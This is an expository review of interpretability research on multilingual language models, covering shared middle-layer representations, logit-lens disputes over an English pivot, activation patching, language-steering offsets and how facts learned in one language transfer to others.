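The model processes the English and Chinese prompts in much the same way. Lindsey and colleagues classed 27 features as multilingual on these prompts, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three diagrams after they removed the less important features.

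The researchers then changed each part of the computation separately. When they suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from English, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the prompt. Replacing the early features that identify the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

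These swaps are good evidence that the languages share parts of the model's computation, because features found in English had the expected effect in French and Chinese. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, which is outside the model's usual range. Lindsey and colleagues also chose cases where their method worked well, and it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

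### Overlap at each depth

To look beyond single prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. If $A$ is the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and $B$ the set active in its translation, the overlap at a given layer is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For example, if each version activates 100 features and 40 are the same, the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%. The researchers compared this overlap with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. They found little sharing in the first and last layers and more in the middle, though they chart the results for each layer without giving exact numbers.

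Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference in overlap is especially large between languages with different scripts.

The overlap score rises with the length of the text, a complication that Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) investigated in *Circuits Updates*. A longer text gives irrelevant features more chances to become active, which could inflate the score. They therefore compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with their French translations. Last sentences overlapped more than first sentences, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, last sentences overlapped less. This suggests that the model builds up a fuller shared representation as it processes a text, but Jermyn and Gurnee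 describe the work as preliminary.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern without using features. They ran 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared the vectors at the last token. Unrelated pairs also had high cosine similarity, so the researchers subtracted the average for those pairs. The remaining similarity was greatest in the middle layers. This was also true of BLOOM, whose training text was not dominated by one language.

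Words that look the same in both languages could explain some of this similarity. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) raises this problem for models trained on Finnish and English, where a translation often contains the same names as the original. Subtracting the score for unrelated sentences does not remove this effect, because those sentences contain different names. The problem is smaller for English and Chinese, which write most names in different scripts. The Finnish and English models shared representations in the same middle layers whether or not their training data included translations.

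All these overlap and similarity scores are correlational. They show that translations produce similar activity, but the model might not use the shared part.

### Changing the mix of training languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing depends on how much of the training text is English. They trained four 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other languages split the rest equally. They also trained four 4-layer models on simple stories in the same proportions. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language.

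For every feature $f$ in their transcoders, the researchers counted the text sequences in each language $l$ that activated it at least once, $A_l(f)$. They converted the counts into shares and calculated the normalised entropy:

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{k} A_{k}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\ln p_l(f)$$

A feature active equally often in English and French, and never in the other three languages, has a share of 0.5 for each. Its score is $\ln 2/\ln 5$, or $0.693/1.609 = 0.43$. Some other cases show how the score behaves:

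| Where the feature is active | $H(f)$ |
|---|---|
| English only | 0 |
| English and French equally | 0.43 |
| 80% English, 5% each of the others | 0.48 |
| All five languages equally | 1 |

A feature that activates mostly on English but occasionally on other languages therefore scores higher than one that activates equally on English and French. Weak, irrelevant activations can raise the score a lot.

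Harrasse and colleagues averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. In all four 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The early scores are low partly because many features in the first layers respond to a single token, which usually belongs to one language. This fits the first stage of the account, in which the model is still identifying the words. The tokenizer often splits Arabic words into meaningless pieces, and the layers up to layer 3 mostly reassemble them.

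The rise and fall did not appear in the 4-layer models, where every layer had a similar score. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a minimum size before the pattern emerges. The 4-layer models were also trained on simpler text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size, depth and data.

To test whether English was necessary, Harrasse and colleagues trained another 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its scores followed the same curve and peaked at layers 5 and 6, near the middle. This is strong evidence that sharing does not require English in the training data, at least in a model of this size. However, they found no shared space in their 4-layer models, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it is a fundamental property of the architecture.

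The models are very small, with 177.6 million parameters in the 12-layer ones, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and 68.5 million in the 4-layer ones. The largest model in the study, Llama 3.2 1B, showed a similar pattern except for a jump in the last layer. The researchers suspect the jump comes from features with very small activations, which hardly affect the transcoder's output but greatly affect the entropy.

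Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found a different pattern in the same Llama model. Features shared by at least 9 of 15 languages were most common in the early to middle layers, while features specific to one language were most common in the middle to late layers. The early-layer results may differ because the researchers counted only features active on more than 10% of tokens in at least one language. This threshold excludes the single-token features that make early layers look language-specific in the other study.

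### Shared grammar

Interventions provide stronger evidence but are less common. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that relatively little work tests whether features keep the same causal role across languages.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied concepts such as number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few active features, on layer 16 of 32 in each model. For each concept in each of 23 languages, they also trained a classifier to recognise the concept from the layer's activations, then found the 32 features that influenced the classifier most. Up to 50% of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

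Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama-3-8B to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced accuracy to 64%, so a fairly small set accounted for most of the effect. However, the classifiers are separate from the language model, so their loss of accuracy shows where information about grammar is available but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

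In one experiment, researchers fixed a feature shared across languages at an artificial value while a model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other grammatical concepts. Sometimes the change failed or the output became nonsense, and the researchers had to adjust the strength of the intervention for particular concepts and languages. They examined only layer 16, so their results do not show whether languages share grammar more in the middle layers than elsewhere.

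Sharing also varies between concepts. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that Brinkmann and colleagues found little overlap in the features for negation, and describes the evidence for language-neutral representations as mixed.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided sparse features because these can change from one training run to the next. They instead looked for a single direction in the residual stream that controls a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "The man near the cabinet". If $b$ is the vector from the singular sentence, $s$ the vector from the matching plural sentence and $a$ a direction of length 1, the intervention replaces $b$ with

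$$b' = b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a$$

This gives $b$ the plural sentence's value along $a$ and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers learned $a$ from one language and used it in others. Across 15 languages and three types of grammatical construction, the directions worked in other languages significantly better than in control tests. They worked best between languages with similar grammar.

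This is direct evidence of shared mechanisms, but it does not show that they are only in the middle layers. The directions also transferred at early and late depths, and the important position moved from the start of the sentence towards its end. The four models were also fairly small, at 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

### Moving meaning from one language to another

Wu and colleagues used the shared space to change the sentiment of Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese writing. They subtracted the middle-layer vector for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference, or its reverse, while the model continued a text. Vectors from the English words shifted the sentiment about as well as those from their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, with little loss of fluency or relevance. This shows that the model can use an English-derived direction when writing other languages, but sentiment is a much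 broader property than the meaning of a particular word.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested individual words with activation patching. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts containing five example translations followed by a word to translate. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

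| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

From layer 12, the copied vector carries the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The layers above then take "lemon" from earlier in the prompt and express it in Italian. By layer 17, the vector carries both the language and the concept.

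This result alone does not show that languages share the concept. The model might represent "book" differently in each language and have a separate procedure for translating between each pair. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for the same word across several languages. If each vector is the sum of a common concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{l_i}$, the average over $k$ prompts is

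$$\bar h = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{l_i}$$

If the model represents a concept separately from the language expressing it, averaging the concept's representations across languages would leave the concept intact and blend only the language parts. If the two were inseparable, the average should be a mixture that the model struggles to translate.

The researchers averaged the vectors from five prompts, which had the word for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the result where the "lemon" prompt contained its French word. The model gave the Chinese for "book" with an even higher probability than when they inserted a vector from one prompt. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not produce this increase, so it came from combining languages.

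The experiment also suggests that the shared representations are in the middle layers. The researchers replaced the vectors from a chosen layer upwards, and the model still translated "book" when they started as late as layer 15. The concept appears to reach the last position at around layers 16 to 20, or relative depths of 0.5 to 0.63, so the averaged vectors must be usable at those depths.

This is the best single piece of evidence for shared meaning in the middle layers, because the model had to use the averaged representation to produce its answer. Dumas and colleagues repeated the result in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, and showed that models could also write good definitions from averaged vectors. However, the test covered only simple words. Although what the languages share was enough for translation, the middle layers may also contain information about the original language.

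Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, extended patching to whole sentences in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. They chose sentences that the model translated well from one language but badly from another, for example from Hindi and Kashmiri into English. They copied the last position's vector from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, they copied a vector from a successful translation of a different sentence.

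Copying the matching vector began to help at layer 17, halfway through the layers. It raised the translation score by 1.79 points on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation, while the control lowered the score by 2.35. On reading-test questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, patching layer 16 gave 22% accuracy and patching layer 17 gave 71%. The control reached 26%, about the same as guessing among four options.

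These results show when the answer becomes available at the last position, but they are weaker evidence of shared meaning than the averaging experiment. Answers to the reading test are letters from A to D, so the vector might carry only the letter. When both runs translate into English, the vector might carry only the opening words of the English sentence.

Both patching studies complicate the simplest three-stage account, in which the model handles the output language last. In Llama 2 7B, information about the output language reached the last position before the concept did. In Gemma, a general switch to English appeared at layers 15 and 16, just before the content, while the choice of a specific other language came only around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, at different layers. The order may depend on the task, because Dumas and colleagues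 cite a study of factual recall in which the concept came first.

### Putting the answer into words

Much of the processing that produces a particular language still happens in the late layers. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, a few features in the late layers are active on a large share of the tokens in one language. The values of these features depend largely on features in the early layers and on the token embeddings, so the late layers use information about the language that is available from near the start of the model. This explains how Lindsey and colleagues could change the language of an answer by altering early features.

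Harrasse and colleagues switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, using values from a translated prompt. The equivalent word in the new language moved much higher in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, but making it the top choice usually required changing more features or searching for the right intervention strength. The late features therefore only partly control the output language. Fine-tuning the models on a single language also changed features most in the late layers.

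In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found evidence for the same role in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for features that were always active on text in one language but not on random strings of tokens, and typically found fewer than five per language. These features were most common in the earliest and latest layers. Removing a language's two strongest features at a given layer made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on other languages. Removing the English features, however, hardly affected any language.

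The damage was generally greater in the later layers, which supports the third stage of the account. Part of the difference may arise because fewer layers remain to compensate after a removal near the output. Language-specific features also occur in the middle layers, where Wong and colleagues found moderate numbers of them. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) argues that they occur throughout the model.

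## What the shared middle layers contain: English, neutral concepts or language-marked meaning

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what languages share in the middle layers. In the English-pivot account, the model works in English, so it converts a French question into English internally and converts the answer into French near the output. In the neutral-concept account, the model uses concepts that belong to no language, though they lie nearer to English words because English dominates the training text. In the language-marked account, the middle layers represent meaning in a form that always includes information about its language.

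### The detour through English

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute with a study of Llama 2, whose training text is about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word. For example, a prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", so the right answer was the Chinese word for "flower". They applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt and compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer.

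In the first half of the 80-layer version, the lens's predictions were close to random and included neither word. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the lens gave "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese word, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more probable than "flower" only in the last ten layers. The two smaller versions of Llama 2 showed the same pattern, and so did tests with German, French and Russian.

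In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the best case for the English-pivot account. They had four models, each with at least 27 billion parameters, write 720 sentences. For every word, they checked whether the lens showed its English equivalent in the model's layers. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not pass through English.

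Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison between models because it shares no spellings with English that could produce a false match. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four models.

Schut and colleagues also tested the idea by adding steering vectors for topics such as animals to the model's activations while it wrote in a language other than English. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that if the concepts were equally available from every language, all the vectors should work about equally well.

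That argument has two weaknesses. A model trained mostly on English may represent topics more precisely in English, so English sentences would give a less noisy estimate of a direction that all languages share. The advantage of English vectors is also inconsistent. In the sentiment experiment by Wu and colleagues, they worked only about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones.

### Concepts that lie nearer to English

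Wendler and colleagues do not themselves conclude that Llama 2 translates into English. They measured how much of each representation the output step can respond to, a quantity they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat W_U h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat W_U \hat W_U^\top\rVert_F^2}$$

Here $v$ is the vocabulary size and $\hat W_U$ is the unembedding matrix with each row scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how closely $h$ lines up with the rows for all the tokens, and the denominator measures how closely those rows line up with one another. A value of 1 means $h$ is as close to the tokens as a typical token is.

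In the 80-layer model, token energy stayed at about 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to about 0.3. So even while the lens showed English, most of the representation lay in directions that hardly affect the choice of a word. Those directions could hold the context, the target language or the concept itself. Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space". The lens gives English words the highest probability because their rows in the unembedding matrix line up better with the concepts.

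Evidence from models with different training data supports a pull towards English. Harrasse and colleagues found that the overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. The other languages overlapped more with one another, at 89%. If the models processed these languages through English, their overlap with English should be at least as high.

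Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has its own tokens for whole words. When Llama 2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word or earlier, while in the other languages English still came first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

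### Why the logit lens cannot decide

The English-pivot and neutral-concept accounts can predict the same lens reading. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for the concept of a flower and one for English. The unembedding row for "flower" is (2, 1), and the row for its Chinese equivalent is (1, 0). The concept coordinate then raises the logits of both words, but it raises the English word's logit twice as much.

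| Representation | Logit for "flower" | Logit for the Chinese word | Share for "flower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0): concept only | 8 | 4 | 98% |
| (3, 1): concept and English | 7 | 3 | 98% |

The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 4 in both cases, so the lens gives "flower" the same 98% share whether or not the representation contains anything English. If we added a third coordinate where both rows are zero, its value could mark the text as French or Chinese without changing that share.

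Real features can behave similarly. Andrylie and colleagues multiplied language-specific features by the unembedding matrix. Features from shallower layers often pointed to English or mixed-language tokens, while those from deeper layers increasingly pointed to tokens in their own language. A feature can therefore mark text as belonging to another language and still point to English tokens under the logit lens.

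Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the lens with two other methods on the same representations. The first, the tuned lens, applies a learned transformation to make a middle layer's vector resemble the final layer's before the output step. The second does not use the output step. It fits a normal (bell-shaped) distribution to each language's representations at a layer, then calculates which language's distribution a new representation most probably belongs to.

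On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave English much more weight than the cloud method did. The gap was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, at relative depths between 0.5 and 0.75. The tuned lens favoured the language of the task, but its training pushes it towards the final answer, so it could hide a real detour through English. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason.

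Bayazit and colleagues cannot say which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly. Their cloud method detects which language's typical region a vector falls in, and a vector could fall in the French region even if its content was organised around English. But some of the variation clearly comes from the models. When neither the source nor the target of a translation was English, the lens gave English words fairly high probabilities in Llama 2, lower ones in Aya-23, and the lowest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. Instruction tuning caused little systematic shift towards English as measured by either kind of method, although it might be expected to increase the role of English.

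### Language stays readable at every layer

The language-marked account draws on *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (October 2026), in which Martins and Dunn tested the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B on 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the token vectors in each sentence, calculated the centre of each language's sentences, and checked which centre each sentence was nearest to. If a layer held only meaning, the three versions of a sentence would lie in the same place, and the nearest centre would match the sentence's language about a third of the time.

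They also trained a classifier at each layer to recognise over 200 languages. They scored each classifier by F1, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Layer | Portuguese nearest own centre | Spanish nearest own centre | French nearest own centre | F1 for over 200 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 0.91 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.1% | 0.88 |
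| 16 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

The middle layers are almost as easy to classify as the outer ones. On transcripts of TED talks, the share nearest the correct centre was somewhat lower, but at least 92% for every language and layer.

A classifier could identify the language partly from traces of the original characters left over from the token embeddings, because different languages mostly use different tokens. Thai, which has its own script, scored at least 0.99 at every layer, while Hindi, which shares a script with several other languages, scored about 0.75.

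Martins and Dunn address this in another experiment, using 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one and measured how much the representation of the ambiguous sentence moved. Its tokens stayed the same, so any movement had to come from the context. The movement was larger in the middle layers than in the first and last, which suggests that the middle layers actively track the language.

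However, the distances in this experiment are not always reliable. At layer 15, all the test sentences were nearest the French centre, even those with clear Portuguese or Spanish context. The centres came from parliamentary speech and the test sentences from news, so differences in length or style may have affected the result.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers, found a clearer trend with depth in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average vectors for the benchmark's 32 languages became steadily less similar with depth and were furthest apart in layers 22 to 32, where the model has to choose words. Classifiers could already identify the language with more than 99% accuracy in the middle of the model, from layer 14 onwards.

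These results rule out the simplest version of the English pivot, at least in the models tested. If the model converted every sentence into English and kept nothing else, translations from Portuguese, Spanish and French would coincide. The results do not rule out a model that works in English while also retaining information about the original language. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that the results do not rule out shared concepts either.

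### A worked example: meaning plus an offset

Easily readable language and fully shared meaning can exist in the same representation. Suppose each representation is the sum of a meaning vector $z_m$, which is the same in every language, and an offset $o_l$, which is the same for every sentence in language $l$:

$$h_l(m) = z_m + o_l$$

Let the first two coordinates hold the meaning and the third hold the language, with 5 for Portuguese and −5 for Spanish. Four sentences then have these representations:

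| Sentence | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, −5) |
| B | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, −5) |
| C | (−1, 0, 5) | (−1, 0, −5) |
| D | (0, −1, 5) | (0, −1, −5) |

A classifier can identify the language perfectly from the sign of the third coordinate. The Portuguese centre is (0, 0, 5) and the Spanish centre is (0, 0, −5). Every Portuguese sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the Portuguese centre and −0.98 with the Spanish centre, so the nearest-centre test would also score 100%.

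CKA between the two languages is nevertheless exactly 1, because centring removes an offset that is the same for every sentence.

Cosine similarity can accurately describe the same eight points and still support either conclusion, depending on which pairs are compared. Portuguese A has a similarity of 0.96 with Portuguese B, which has a different meaning, but −0.92 with its own Spanish translation. By this measure, language matters far more than meaning. However, Portuguese A is closer to Spanish A, at −0.92, than to Spanish B, at −0.96. The semantic hub hypothesis uses this second comparison, which supports shared meaning.

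Martins and Dunn could look for shared meaning in their own data by subtracting each language's centre and checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language is its translation. In the example, the nearest neighbour would always be the translation.

The same form is also compatible with the lens results. If $z_m$ lines up best with English words, and the offset lies mostly in directions that the output step ignores, the lens will show English while a classifier recognises Portuguese. The later layers would then use the offset to produce a Portuguese word. This combination of the neutral-concept and language-marked accounts fits the evidence better than the English pivot, especially since Dumas and colleagues showed that a model can use a concept averaged over several languages.

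Schut and colleagues applied the same kind of sum to facts. They modelled the representation of "the capital of Canada" as a vector for Ottawa plus a vector for English, and its Dutch version as the same Ottawa vector plus a vector for Dutch. Mixing the two representations in different proportions mostly kept the answer correct and changed only its language. This is a lenient test, because both representations already led to the right answer. The mixtures also tended to produce answers in English, which suggests that the model does not treat the two languages equally.

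### What the simple model leaves out

A constant offset makes a strong prediction about steering vectors. If someone subtracts the representation of "bad" from that of "good" in the same language, the offset cancels:

$$(z_{\text{good}} + o_l) - (z_{\text{bad}} + o_l) = z_{\text{good}} - z_{\text{bad}}$$

The result should be the same in every language. Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors for the same concept were fairly similar across languages but not identical, and that part of the difference was related to the language itself. Noise could explain some of the rest, but the meaning vectors probably also vary with the language. A more realistic model would add a third term, $r_{m,l}$, for what is specific to one meaning in one language. CKA falls below 1 when this term is large enough to change how the sentences are arranged.

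Some grammatical words have no exact English equivalent. French "du", for example, combines "of" and "the" and marks the following noun as masculine. The lens rarely showed grammatical words passing through English in Llama or Aya, and Harrasse and colleagues found that their models handled determiners largely with language-specific features.

A single offset also cannot describe translation, where the model must represent two languages. When it translates French into Chinese, it may mark the source language and the output language separately, at different positions and layers.

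Rare languages are another difficulty. *CLaS-Bench* tried to change the language of an answer by adding the difference between two languages' average vectors. For Maltese, this scored 15.6 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for a written instruction in English. The model could evidently write Maltese, but adding one constant vector was not enough to make it do so.

### Testing whether the model uses the offset

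The classifiers cannot show whether later layers use the offset, but the language-steering experiments in *CLaS-Bench* provide evidence that they do. If $\bar h^{\text{target}}$ and $\bar h^{\text{source}}$ are the average activations for two languages at a layer, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{\bar h^{\text{target}} - \bar h^{\text{source}}}{\lVert \bar h^{\text{target}} - \bar h^{\text{source}}\rVert}$$

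where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The benchmark's score is high only if the answer is both in the target language and relevant to the question. Adding the offset scored 84.5 on average over the 32 languages, against about 67 for written instructions. The change in language therefore usually left the content intact.

The directions that best identify a language were much less effective at producing it. Steering with the direction learned by a classifier scored 48.6 on average and only 9.0 for Greek, where steering with the difference between averages scored 88.4. High classification accuracy is a poor guide to which directions the model uses.

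Qian and Scherrer found a similar mismatch in Gemma 3 4B. They computed the average difference between prompts asking for English and prompts asking for another language, then added it at the last position. At layer 16, this raised the translation score against an English reference by 29.4 points, about as much as copying in the vector from a successful translation into English. The content of that translation made no measurable difference. Adding the average difference therefore switches the output to English without supplying the meaning. But each prompt ended with the name of the target language, so the difference may encode which language to answer in rather than the language in which the model holds the meaning.

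A difference between closely related languages could be easy to detect but have almost no effect on the model's output. At layers 24 and 25, a few sparse features captured more than 90% of the direction separating Swedish from Norwegian Nynorsk, or Russian from Ukrainian. Yet changing those features at the last position did not switch the language, and copying the whole vector switched it in only 6% to 7% of cases.

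Other evidence suggests that the offset affects more than the choice of output language. *When Less Language is More* (2025) reports that removing language-specific information from a model's activations significantly improved its reasoning across languages, and that removing it in the middle layers worked best. If later layers processed the meaning independently of the offset, removing the offset should not have affected reasoning.

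A fuller test would start with questions that a model answers correctly in French, preferably ones with numerical answers that are the same in every language. Researchers would estimate each language's offset from parallel texts, so that the shared meaning cancels out. They would then remove the French offset in the middle layers, or replace it with the Swahili one, and compare the effect with a random change of equal size. The edit would have to cover every position in several successive layers, because the model could otherwise recover the language from the positions or layers left unedited.

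Scoring the explanations separately for language and correctness would show whether and how later layers use the offset. If neither score changed more than in the random control, later layers would not be using it. If only the language changed, the offset would be acting as a label for the output language. If correctness changed, the model would be processing the same meaning differently in different languages.

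The experiment could also test the English pivot by removing any component along the English offset from the model's activations on the French prompts. If the model had converted the question into English, its answers should get worse, and by more than after removing the component along the Italian offset. If it represented a concept that merely lies near English words, removing the English component should affect its answers little.

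## What fine-tuning in one language does in the others

In the three-stage account, the middle layers handle meaning in a form that languages share. If so, fine-tuning that changes those layers should affect every language the model knows, while changes to the late layers should mostly affect the language of the training text.

Suppose someone teaches a model, in English, that an invented novelist was born in Kuwait City. If a middle layer then adds the idea of Kuwait City whenever the residual stream represents that novelist's birthplace, a question in German should trigger it too, and the late layers only have to produce the German words. But the model should answer the German question no better than before if training has only made the English tokens more likely near the output.

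### Where a model changes when it improves in one language

Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 12-layer multilingual model on Arabic, German or Chinese. They then trained the base model's transcoder further on each copy's activations and used cosine similarity to compare every feature before and after.

Harrasse and colleagues found the largest changes in the late layers for all three languages, and much smaller ones in the middle. In the last layer, the features that had changed most made words in the training language more likely. Features in the first layer stayed almost the same, but the early layers did learn something, since the Arabic and German copies became better at joining fragments of words. The Chinese copy became worse at it.

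The three-stage account predicts this result, but the result supports it only weakly, because almost all supervised fine-tuning changes the late layers most, whatever the training data. Comparing the model with a copy trained for equally long on the original mix of languages would show how much of the change in the late layers is specific to learning one language. Some of the measured change may also come from retraining the transcoder.

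Another of their experiments suggests that weak languages can also have problems before the output stage. The model trained on 90% English failed to complete the Arabic version of "The opposite of 'men' is". A group of features for men and women was active in the English version but missing in the Arabic one. When the researchers added these features to the residual stream and turned down features that copied the word "men", the model gave the right Arabic answer. They searched for an intervention strength that worked, so the result shows that the late layers could express the answer once they received it, but not that the model normally comes close to doing so. The missing features appeared in Arabic when English made up only 50% of the training text.

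### Facts learned in one language

Invented facts give a cleaner test because they cannot have been in the model's pretraining data. TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate all 4,000 pairs from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They then trained every parameter of Qwen2.5-7B on the facts in one language and tested it on them in all five languages.

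To score an answer $x$ against the reference $y$, they used a separate model that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If $P_E$, $P_C$ and $P_N$ are these three probabilities, the score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{P_E(x,y)+P_E(y,x)}{2}\,\bigl(1-P_C(x,y)\bigr)\bigl(1-P_N(x,y)\bigr)$$

An answer with 0.9 for entailment in both directions, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.08 for neither scores 0.81, or 81 out of 100. Human checkers agreed with the scoring model in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the language.

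The researchers repeated the training with Gemma2-9B. Each cell below gives Qwen's score and then Gemma's:

| Facts learned in | Asked in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 / 97 | 14 / 12 | 11 / 86 | 15 / 47 | 10 / 31 |
| Chinese | 8 / 14 | 82 / 91 | 9 / 16 | 14 / 47 | 4 / 10 |
| German | 16 / 53 | 12 / 18 | 90 / 95 | 16 / 27 | 7 / 28 |
| Russian | 12 / 24 | 13 / 35 | 5 / 62 | 95 / 90 | 7 / 26 |
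| Turkish | 11 / 19 | 10 / 6 | 5 / 18 | 11 / 15 | 99 / 91 |

Qwen learns the facts well in the training language but can hardly state them in any other. Even the low scores may include some correct guesses, since an author's birthplace, when given in a question, can suggest a likely name or genre. The table covers only two authors and 40 questions, the 1% of authors whom the researchers later tried to make the model forget. But Qwen's scores on the other 198 authors are similar after training in English, at 92 in English and 8 to 17 in the other languages.

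Learning the facts in several languages barely helped Qwen in the others. After training in Chinese, German and Russian together, it scored 27 in English and 12 in Turkish. After training in English, Chinese and Russian, it scored 19 in German and 7 in Turkish. If Qwen had built one shared record of each fact that it could easily express in any language, training in three languages should have been enough for a fourth.

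Gemma learned in English and scored 86 in German, 75 points above Qwen, so Qwen's failure is not a general property of multilingual models. With 40 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 8 points, which is far too small to explain that gap.

Gemma's results also show that difficulty with the output language cannot be the whole problem. Answering in German, it scored 86 when it had learned the facts in English, 62 when it had learned them in Russian, 18 in Turkish and 16 in Chinese. If the only problem were writing these facts in German, all four scores should have been low. The score depends on the pair of languages, so some of the difficulty must come from using a German question to retrieve a fact learned in Chinese, or from expressing that particular fact in German.

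Preference training carries over to other languages just as unevenly. When Xiang and colleagues used DPO in one language to make Qwen refuse questions about certain authors, the effect in other languages ranged from strong to nearly absent.

### Asking in one language and answering in another

Xiang and colleagues then kept the question in one language and told Qwen to answer in the language it had learned the facts in. For facts learned in English, this raised the score by 61 points for German questions, 30 for Russian, 29 for Chinese and 27 for Turkish. Adding these gains to the earlier scores gives about 72 for German and 37 to 45 for the other three languages, compared with 93 for questions in English.

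So in many cases the model could use a German question to find a fact it had seen only in English, which means training had not tied the fact to the question's exact English wording. Much of what looked like missing knowledge was difficulty producing the answer in German. This is what one would expect if languages share a representation of the question in the middle layers and training has linked that representation to an answer that the late layers can express only in English.

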